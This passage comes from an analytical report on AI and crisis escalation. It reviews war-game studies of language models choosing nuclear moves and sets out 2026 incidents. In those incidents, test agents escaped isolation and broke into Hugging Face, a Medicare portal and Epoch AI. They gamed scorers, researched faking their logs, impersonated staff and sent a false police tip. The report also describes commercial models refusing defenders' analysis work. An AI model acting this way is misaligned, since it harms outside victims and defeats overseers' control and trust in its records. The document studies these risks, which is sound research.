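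Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not tell them that the world was a simulation. They warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results, and did not present the results as a forecast of how AI decision-makers would behave in general. Results from the untuned version of GPT-4 call for particular caution because it had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, and Rivera and colleagues reported them separately for that reason. All five models are also several generations old.

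Lamparth and colleagues gave the crisis near Taiwan to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and compared the models' choices with those of human experts, a comparison many simulations lack. They ran 80 games for each version of the experiment. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only ten and nine actions, respectively.

All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire until the other side fired first, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets automatically. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the president's priorities in the briefing, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis.

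The models also failed to reproduce the disagreements within a committee. When they wrote a discussion between six advisers, the advisers agreed with one another in what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the outcome. RAND's players disagreed about China, about shutting down infrastructure and about what to tell the public. A simulated committee would probably have missed much of this disagreement, and with it the chance that one sceptical adviser might stop a mistaken accusation.

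### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose their actions simultaneously, and these could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions, adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

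At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats against cities. Payne contrasts this with the record since 1945, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war. The figures by model are:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear level | Reached threats against cities | Reached strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
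| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column somewhat overstates actual use because Payne counted every action with a value of 450 or more, including two that are threats to attack cities. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to such a threat would appear in the column without having used a nuclear weapon. In the last column, GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower action and a simulated accident raised it. Gemini 3 Flash made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, in the fourth turn of a game.

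In that game's scenario, the opponent was about to launch. The prompt stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act first would bring certain destruction. A model that accepts these statements has a strong reason to attack, so its choice shows little about what it would do with ambiguous evidence. Given the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 instead began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, and reasoned that flawed intelligence could trigger the war it was trying to prevent.

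GPT-5.2's behavior varied most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75 per cent of them. In one case its reasoning was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was certain defeat. Payne suggests that safety training gave it a high threshold for escalation that enough pressure could overcome.

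The deadline may not be the only cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. In one, the regime faced destruction, and in another, whichever side held more territory on the last turn won an entire mineral deposit. Payne acknowledges that he cannot separate the effects of deadlines and stakes. The 75 per cent win rate is also based on only eight games, of which six were won.

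Payne's scoring gives the models a more general reason to escalate. The side that chooses the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Civilian deaths do not affect who wins. In one game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, one side was 3.95 points behind on turn five. Two turns later, it threatened its opponent's cities while the opponent threatened only its forces, and the gap between these choices won it the game.

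Another rule rewards the first use of nuclear weapons. A threat against cities counts for no more than a lesser threat against military forces until someone has used a tactical nuclear weapon, after which it counts in full. Payne included this rule to represent the importance of crossing the nuclear threshold, but it also lets a model make its later threats more valuable by crossing that threshold.

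The scoring may also help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing, a result Payne finds alarming. A concession can end a real war before the damage grows, but in the game it gives up territory and brings the player closer to defeat. Human players might also have refused to concede under these rules. The study had no human players, so it is unclear how much of the escalation was due to the models rather than the rules.

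Payne anticipates a different criticism, that the Cold War setting determined how the models behaved. He replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently in the same setting. This answers that criticism well but is weaker against the objection to the scoring, because all three models played under rules that favoured escalation. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in the games without deadlines, so the rules did not force a model to escalate, though they penalised it for holding back.

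### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne's experiment most resembles the grid case where it includes actions that neither side chose. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, which included even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving the action one to three steps up the ladder. The model responsible learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the more aggressive action.

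Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts encouraged the models to consider telling the opponent that an action had been unintended, but none did. Some treated the accident as an advantage. Gemini 3 Flash, playing against itself, reasoned that the opponent would now think it more willing to take risks, and planned to exploit that impression. The opponents took the accidents as evidence of an aggressive character.

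Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. In these games, though, the suspicion was often justified. Suppose an accident happens 10 per cent of the time, and a rival deliberately goes beyond its announced action in 60 per cent of the remaining turns. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded its announcements about that often at the highest levels. When such a rival goes further than it said it would, the chance that this was an accident is

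0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 16 per cent.

If the rival deliberately goes further than it announced only 10 per cent of the time, close to GPT-5.2's overall rate, the chance that an action beyond what it announced was an accident rises to 53 per cent. A history of honest announcements therefore makes an accident easier to recognise, even before anyone tries to explain it.

The comparison with the grid case is limited because Payne's accidents made a state's own action more severe, while A's government had not acted at all. The models may also have stayed silent because looking dangerous could win territory in the game. A's government would have strong reasons to speak up, especially if it feared retaliation for something it had not done.

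### The same models with other questions

Two studies from August 2026 tested some of the same models on nuclear decisions. They help show how much Payne's results depend on the way he set up the choice, though neither repeated his tournament.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision at the end of an invented crisis. The model advises the only country with nuclear weapons. Its opponent cannot retaliate, and a nuclear strike guarantees victory. The prompt sets victory as the goal and does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the problem as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The scenarios ranged from one in which the country was losing to one in which it would win without the strike.

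Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI, used a format closer to a staff briefing in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real states in the decision-maker's role. They asked eight models every question five times and shuffled the order of the answers, which produced about 380,000 responses. Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject because, according to Rivera and colleagues, it is one of the companies building military decision systems on language models for the US government.

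GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

| Study | The choice | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long crisis with no deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games |
| Payne | A crisis with a deadline | Reached it in every game |
| Touchent | A launch that guarantees victory without retaliation | Launched in every run in English |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options, including no escalation | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

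A long game offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does, but this cannot explain the whole gap, since Touchent also asked for only one decision. In Touchent's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every English run of two scenarios and in 53 per cent of runs of the third, even though the country in the third was already winning. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, it chose nuclear use in only 1.9 per cent of its answers, although that was the highest rate of any model tested.

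These figures make it unsafe to generalize about a model's willingness to use nuclear weapons. They also weaken any claim that the high rates in Payne's games would appear in an ordinary briefing. The high rates are still relevant, because an official in a crisis might well write a prompt like Payne's or Touchent's, with a deadline, a demand to win and no mention of civilians.

Jensen and colleagues found that models were more willing to threaten nuclear force than to recommend using it. Together, the two options made up between 8 and 23 per cent of answers on escalation, depending on the model. This share rose for three of the eight models when added sentences warned of a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as an option. Seven of the eight chose the nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues do not judge whether that difference is a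 bias or a sensible response to North Korea's position.

Language can also affect the advice. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised the country that was winning anyway, the model launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning mentioned moral costs that the prompt did not. Touchent then kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

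The jump from 40 to 93 per cent is as striking as the difference between the languages, because the prompt was already in English and the only change was an instruction to do all the analysis in English. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent did not test Chinese, Russian, Hindi or Urdu, so the study cannot show how advice would differ between most pairs of nuclear rivals. It does raise the possibility that officials in A and B would receive different advice from the same model about the same incident because each group wrote in its own language.

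A language model may give different advice when asked the same question again. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and at least four agreed 67 per cent of the time. Asking several times is easy and would reveal much of this instability. But if B's analysts asked only once how to respond to the blackout and copied the answer into a briefing paper, B's leaders would see a single firm recommendation and not know that asking again might have produced a different one.

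## AI agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

The language models in those studies chose moves from a list and harmed nobody. In 2026, agents built on similar models broke into the computers of several companies and a government agency during testing by the agents' developers. The grid case assumes that an AI agent might act against outsiders without orders, and that the victim might not find out who was responsible for some time. These incidents are the first real evidence on both points.

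### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began to bypass the isolation on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

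OpenAI had asked the agents to attack practice targets, but nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The incident therefore fits the definition of a rogue AI, though imperfectly, because OpenAI went some way towards authorising the attack when it removed the safeguards and told the agents to break into systems.

OpenAI and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI describes the attack as cheating, saying the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and went to look for them. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI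 had not sanctioned, and that 700 of them later joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The Redwood researcher's summary, which has the same title (Greenblatt, 2026), supports this reading by noting that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours and spent the following days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

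According to both accounts, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems in pursuit of a test score. This is the second of the four routes to war, in which an agent trespasses on a sensitive system while pursuing some other aim. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. At least one agent on the message board judged another's activity malicious and refused to take part, so some of the agents could recognise an attack.

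METR's investigation was limited to dates that OpenAI set, and it excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour and OpenAI's own response. The transcripts are also less reliable than they look. Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they researched extensively how to fake, edit or delete their own records, and built working prototypes for faking some entries. B already had reason to fear that people in A might tamper with an agent's logs before handing them over, and would also have to consider whether the agent had tampered with them first.

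### Whom Hugging Face suspected

Hugging Face detected the intrusion early in the week of 13 July and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the entire attack, and that the company did not know which model the system used. The company had reported the intrusion to the police. Its staff had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate the real damage from decoys. They first tried commercial models, which refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. B's analysts might meet the same refusals in the first hours after the blackout.

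Hugging Face named no suspect or foreign state, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, assumed that somebody had sent the agents. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that his staff had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". The article also reports that the company's analysis had found no human starting or directing the attack, which is hard to reconcile with his remark.

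Hugging Face's chief executive reasonably assumed that people had chosen the target. Earlier that month, the security firm Sysdig had described what it believed was the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, and criminals were behind attacks of that kind. Hugging Face had correctly worked out that software did the hacking, but he was wrong that people had chosen the target, and B's investigators could make the same mistake. His mistake did no harm because he blamed nobody in particular. Hugging Face had no rival that it already expected to attack it, and it had no means of striking back at one.

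### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had exposed any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the intruders. If the police had asked that day whether OpenAI was involved, an honest employee would have said no.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and called Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It also reported that its own evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had traced to the agents. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the two companies were investigating the same event. Delangue said the same day that he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm,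 according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Once the companies shared what they knew, they needed less than a day to connect OpenAI to the break-in at Hugging Face. They reached that point partly by luck. The alert of 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and those attacks played no part in the break-in. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have gone for weeks without connecting itself to the news.

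It had also passed over earlier signs:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and advised that it could continue.
- On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut that service down. The tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents got out again.

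OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. Its incident response leaders had not realised that the agents were communicating with each other. In the grid case, a company in A could similarly have most of the relevant facts in its files before the blackout and still be unable to answer its own government's questions the day after.

### Australia's Medicare portal

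The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was doing research on public spending on medicine, which OpenAI had assigned it as part of an internal evaluation, not a hacking test. It tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency, and failed. Then, at four or five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public files containing totals and internal file names. OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had read patients' records.

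Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed the intrusion, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled these in parliament in November. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing the records of billions of agent runs for signs of misbehaviour. Nearly a month later, at 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI sent an email to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws.

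Staff at Services Australia opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They began testing the claim after the weekend, confirmed it on 15 September and classed the impact as low. They then took the portal offline and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

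Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September, during the UN General Assembly. He complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to notify the government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the month between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". A task force was to consider whether anyone had broken the law. The breach may also have affected three other public bodies, including the statistics agency that had denied the agent access.

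Australian officials had no chance to blame anyone else, because the email that told them of the breach also named the culprit. If an analyst had spotted the intrusion in June, they might have spent almost eight weeks speculating, since OpenAI could not have identified its agent until August unless somebody had told it where to look. Criminals would have been high on the list of suspects, because thieves had taken customer data from a series of large Australian companies since 2022. So would China, because in 2024 the Australian Signals Directorate had publicly blamed APT40, a Chinese state group, for intrusions into Australian networks. We can only guess whether officials would have settled on either, but the true explanation would have seemed far-fetched to most of them, because Hugging Face had not yet been attacked.

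### Other intrusions, and a false tip to the police

OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had also probed US government websites. Once Washington knew the agents belonged to an American company, it had no foreign power to suspect. If the same traffic had come from a Chinese company's agents, Washington could still have suspected the Chinese government after learning who owned them.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and Google each disclosed break-ins at three real organisations. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* dates the Claude incidents to between April and July 2026 and those involving Google's Gemini model to May. In both cases, somebody had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. These cases are weaker evidence of unauthorised action than the Medicare one. A model told to attack a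 practice network that reaches a real one through a faulty set-up may have followed its instructions as well as it could, though this makes no difference to the victim.

The article also lists a stranger case from July, in which an Anthropic model invented an anonymous tip about a homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police. This is an example of the fourth route, false information that reaches officials, but it differs in an important way from the false report about the Chinese cargo ship. That report was a response to an analyst's request, whereas the police had asked for nothing. One false tip to a police department is a small matter, but a similar message sent by an agent to a military hotline during a crisis would be harder to dismiss, particularly if it contained a true detail that the officers could check.

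In the most closely observed case, Trajectory Labs, a research firm, tested how agents built on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would behave when they could not do what they had been asked. It told them to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. The problems supposedly came from a benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. On 20 October about forty agents began probing Epoch's real website for passwords and private records. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents got no private data.

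Epoch noticed the agents while they were at work and opened a channel for them to write to its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that 487 messages arrived in three hours, some from agents posing as Epoch employees or as engineers with a professional interest in the data. B might not be able to find out who sent an agent by asking it, since these agents had a clear reason to lie about who they were, and some did. Epoch learned where the agents came from when Trajectory Labs read its transcripts and got in touch the next morning. Even then, Epoch had to take the firm's word for which model was involved.

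Trajectory Labs moved the test to a copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were on a copy, found the address of the real site and connected to it, getting past the measures meant to stop them.

### How strong the evidence of unordered action is

These incidents show that AI agents sometimes break into outsiders' systems without being told to. The agents involved ran on models from at least three companies. METR had already recorded dozens of other cases of misbehaviour across the large AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst of them.

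How often agents enter other organisations' systems is much less clear. OpenAI searched billions of runs and has disclosed a small number of intrusions, so the rate per run must be tiny, unless the search missed a great many. Nearly all the known cases come from tests under unusual conditions. Some of the tasks given to the agents at Hugging Face could not be solved, and neither could any of those given to the agents at Epoch. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and controls of its public products. OpenAI measured this itself, after the event, but a drop of some size is believable.

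This is reassuring about the agents that customers use, but less so about the grid case. Companies test their most capable models on a very large scale before adding the safeguards, and one intrusion in the wrong place would be enough. The Medicare agent is the most worrying case because it had an ordinary research task and treated a refusal as an obstacle.

None of these agents was trying to provoke anyone. No AI is yet known to have taken the first route, setting two parties against each other for its own ends.

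### From the act to the notification

| Incident | When the agents acted | When the responsible company identified them | When the victim was told | Time from act to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June (US date) | 11 or 12 August | 10 September | 84 days |
| Epoch AI | 20 October | By the next morning | 21 October | About a day |

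TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives a figure of 84 days for Medicare, which runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the figure is 83 days.

The amount of material to search probably explains much of the variation. Trajectory Labs had forty agents and read their transcripts the same night or the next morning. OpenAI had to search billions of runs for Medicare, with no complaint from a victim to narrow the search. A company whose agent had blacked out a foreign city would at least know which night's runs to search, so it might need days rather than the weeks OpenAI needed.

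Seven days is more than 300 times the half-hour flight of a missile between the United States and Russia. If the agent's intrusion made B believe that missiles were coming, an investigation of this kind would come too late to help.

The time needed for identification is closer to the time a state might take to decide on conventional retaliation. India fired missiles at Pakistan fifteen days after the killings at Pahalgam. If B followed the same timetable, an identification as quick as the one at Hugging Face would arrive about a week before B's strikes, while one as slow as Medicare's would arrive more than two months after them. RAND's exercise gave its players the answer after a week, which is realistic judged by the Hugging Face case but generous judged by Medicare's.

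### An intrusion that somebody did order

An AI agent that breaks into a system may be a government's tool rather than a rogue, and there was already an example before 2026. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group, which it called GTG-1002. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People picked the targets and approved the important steps.

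A victim would have had trouble telling this campaign from the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic could distinguish them because it ran the model and could see the accounts and what their users had typed. Outside researchers lacked this access, and some complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for them to check its conclusion.

The transcripts would have needed careful reading too, because the records of GTG-1002's real espionage campaign and OpenAI's accident both begin with a request for a security test. GTG-1002's operators got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a security company that was testing its clients' defences. The most useful difference is where the target came from. People gave Claude its list of victims, while the agents at OpenAI arrived at Hugging Face by themselves. An investigator in the grid case should check whether a person or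 the agent first mentioned B's power company. A state that expected such an investigation could try to hide its choice, perhaps by setting a task that an agent could hardly finish without breaking into B's grid.

Anthropic's report also gives a reasonable investigator grounds to suspect a state before any evidence comes in. After November 2025, anyone who found an AI agent in a government network knew that a state had done this before. The incidents of 2026 make an accident more plausible, since investigators now know of several. How much weight each precedent gets will depend on who is investigating, and a government that already suspects its rival will find the espionage case easier to remember.

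### What would fail between hostile states

The victims in these incidents were all companies or the government of a friendly country. Nobody died, and the agents took or searched for data without damaging anything the public depends on. The companies whose agents were responsible discovered this themselves and admitted it. Only some of these conditions would hold in a rivalry between A and B.

OpenAI identified the Medicare intrusion from records it already had, without help from Australia. A company in A could probably find its own agents the same way, however bad relations with B were.

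The quick exchange of evidence would not happen in the radar case. Hugging Face announced its break-in within days and then told OpenAI which credentials it had replaced. B was already reluctant to tell A's government what it had found, and would be at least as reluctant to give a company in A a list of B's leaked passwords. Without that list, the company would have nothing to match against its own files.

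Voluntary disclosure also looks doubtful. OpenAI waited nearly a month before telling Australia, a US ally, about an intrusion that Australia later classed as low in impact. A company that found its AI had blacked out a city in a rival state would have to admit something far worse, and its government might well step in. Even the victim sought to limit publicity in the Australian case. On 18 September, the head of cyber security at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides consented. If A and its company hid the cause of a deadly blackout in B for a week, B would later learn that they had known it all along.

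Hugging Face and Australia also accepted OpenAI's explanation. Albanese complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he regarded the incident as the company's doing. B would have less reason to trust such an explanation.

The agents caused no deaths mainly because the systems they happened to reach held code repositories and health statistics. Good relations between the parties had little to do with it. Agents that behaved the same way could have reached a hospital or a substation. If people had died as a result, the public would have been angry from the first day, long before anyone at the responsible company had opened the logs.

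In all the cases, the company responsible could also identify its agents. This is unsurprising, because the public knows about these intrusions mostly through companies that looked for them and disclosed them. If a developer never looked, an intrusion by its agent would be recorded as the work of unknown hackers. The developer may not even have the records. When Hugging Face first described its attacker, it said the agents might be running on an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Z.ai, for example, has no transcript of what Hugging Face did with its open model GLM-5.2 that week. If an agent running on such a model damaged B's grid from a rented server in A, B could know exactly which model it was and still have no developer who could say what the agent had been told to do.

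## When a government says its AI acted alone

Suppose the company in A does have the records. Two days after the blackout, its staff find that their agent broke into B's grid while looking for computing capacity. A's president calls B's president and says that an AI did it and nobody ordered it to. If B's president believes this, the crisis probably turns into a dispute over damages. If he doesn't, A has weakened its position by confirming that the agent came from A.

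### Why a denial proves little

A guilty government would also say its AI acted alone. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the US government claimed it was a weather research aircraft that had strayed off course after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. Two days later Nikita Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot alive.

By Bayes' rule, a statement lowers B's suspicion only if A would be less likely to make it when guilty than when innocent. If A would blame an AI whatever had happened, B's belief in A's guilt stays at 89 per cent in the crisis version of the grid example. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no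 deliberate attack was under way. A denial can also be sincere but wrong, because a president may not know what his own intelligence service has done.

Other countries can remain unconvinced by a government's explanation even after it apologises and pays compensation. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had meant to hit a military supply office and had relied on outdated maps. President Clinton apologised, the CIA dismissed an officer, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building. Chinese officials still called the explanation unconvincing, partly because they could not believe that such a capable military had made such a basic mistake. An AI company known for its technical skill might also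 struggle to convince others that its AI had acted alone.

B's leaders must also believe that an AI could act alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese delegates at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser during the talks, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally regards American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes China rejecting Silicon Valley's warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering" that September.

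An official who rejects talk of extinction can still accept that software sometimes breaks into the wrong computer, and Beijing has recently had reason to accept this. As Alpert points out, news of the break-in at the Australian government portal broke on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said before the summit that the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Chinese officials therefore probably take the possibility of an AI acting alone more seriously than they did in 2024, though they could still doubt that explanation for a particular attack.

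### What would make the claim more believable

B can learn more from an action that a guilty government would rarely take, such as warning B before B has accused anyone. Suppose that when an agent has acted alone, A finds out and warns B half the time, and that a government which had ordered the attack would give such a warning 5 per cent of the time. If criminals were responsible, A would have nothing to report. Under these assumptions, a warning in the crisis example lowers B's belief in A's guilt from 89 to 52 per cent, well below the 80 per cent at which B would retaliate. If no warning comes, B's belief rises to 92 per cent.

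The warning loses much of its value if guilty governments imitate it. If they gave a warning a quarter of the time, hearing one would lower B's belief in the government's guilt only to 84 per cent, and B would still strike. But a guilty government that gives a warning also puts itself at a disadvantage, because it admits where the attack came from and helps B fix the vulnerability.

An innocent government also takes a risk by coming forward, because it may be admitting to something that B would never have traced. It can't warn anyone until it knows about the intrusion, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the one in Australia. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents.

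Other steps could support the claim after an accusation, each at some cost:

| What A does | What it costs an innocent A | Why B might still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the agent's logs | B learns how A's best models find and exploit flaws | A or the agent could have altered them |
| Shuts the system down | Customers lose a service and investigators may lose evidence | An intelligence service can also switch off a tool that has done its work |
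| Pays for the damage | Money, and a precedent for the next incident | The attack may have been worth the price |
| Admits outside inspectors | Strangers see valuable software and perhaps state secrets | The inspectors may see only what A shows them |
| Holds its armed forces back | A weaker position if B attacks anyway | A may only be waiting |

The company could make later tampering with its logs easier to detect by sending an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of them every hour. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match the logs if anyone changed a single character. It doesn't reveal what the logs contain, so the company would have to reveal its secrets only if an incident led to an investigation. But this method would not detect entries that were false when an agent first wrote them, and it could not rule out an order that somebody gave in person.

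Shutting the system down can backfire. If the attacks on B's grid stop minutes after A's president promises to stop them, B may conclude that A controlled the agent all along. A could reduce this suspicion by explaining the shutdown in advance and preserving a copy of the agent for investigators, although B might object to A keeping that copy.

Choosing inspectors is difficult because B would trust its own experts most, and A would suspect them of spying. Experts from a neutral country would be more acceptable but might know less about the system. A mixed team could read the records inside A under supervision, with access only to the runs in question. B would have to choose some of those runs itself, because an investigation limited to runs that A chose would do little to show whether A was telling the truth.

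In a standoff like the one over the island, holding forces back may be the most persuasive step, because a guilty government gives up more by doing so than an innocent one. If A caused the blackout to help its troops land on the island, it loses much of the benefit by keeping its ships in port until B has restored power. An innocent government gives up an opening it had not planned to use. But B would learn much less from A's restraint if A might have intended the blackout as a warning, since a warning has served its purpose as soon as the power fails. A's leaders might also find it hard to keep holding their forces back once they had seen B's missile launchers on the road.

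### The danger of accepting the excuse

In October 2026, Yang Song and Zhang Huyue, in *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI World War"), described both ways B's judgement could go wrong. They argue that the United States and China may be unable to tell whether harm they observe was deliberate. This ambiguity could provoke retaliation or give cover to someone who attacked on purpose.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that A's government would gain 10 points from an attack on B's grid and lose 50 if B retaliated. If nine times out of ten B accepts the excuse that a rogue AI was responsible, A's expected loss is only 5, so the attack is worthwhile. If B never accepts the excuse, the attack is not worthwhile, but B also retaliates against A whenever an AI agent really has acted alone.

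Compensation offers a partial way out of this dilemma. Suppose A has agreed to pay 6 for any damage that an AI on its territory does to B, whoever was responsible. The expected cost of a deliberate attack rises to 11, which is more than A would gain from it, even though B still accepts the excuse nine times out of ten. B can believe A's president and still demand compensation. Clarke and Knake similarly propose that governments should answer for any cyberattack from their soil, but with compensation an innocent A loses money instead of coming under attack. No plausible amount of compensation would deter a government that expected the blackout to win it a war.

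Yang and Zhang also suggest that repeated interaction might encourage restraint. It could help B judge A's excuse too, because real accidents should not keep serving A's interests. If one stray agent in twenty reached a military network, three in a row would do so one time in 8,000. B would be right to stop believing A well before that, unless the agents shared a fault that drew them to such networks. But this test needs several incidents, and a government facing its first deadly one has no pattern to examine.

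Yang and Zhang think each country has a strong incentive to hold back from AI-assisted attacks on the other's banks, communications and power grids, because even the country with the best models remains vulnerable. They cite as a precedent the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by computer for commercial gain. The two governments also set up ways to exchange information and help with each other's investigations.

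Security firms recorded far fewer attacks by groups in China after the agreement. Yang and Zhang acknowledge that the decline had begun earlier and may partly reflect a reorganisation of China's military and cyber agencies. The promise not to support theft "knowingly" was also weak, because a government could answer a complaint by saying that it had not known. A similar promise about power grids would let a government excuse an attack by blaming a rogue AI.

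### Sisson's and Jiang's proposals

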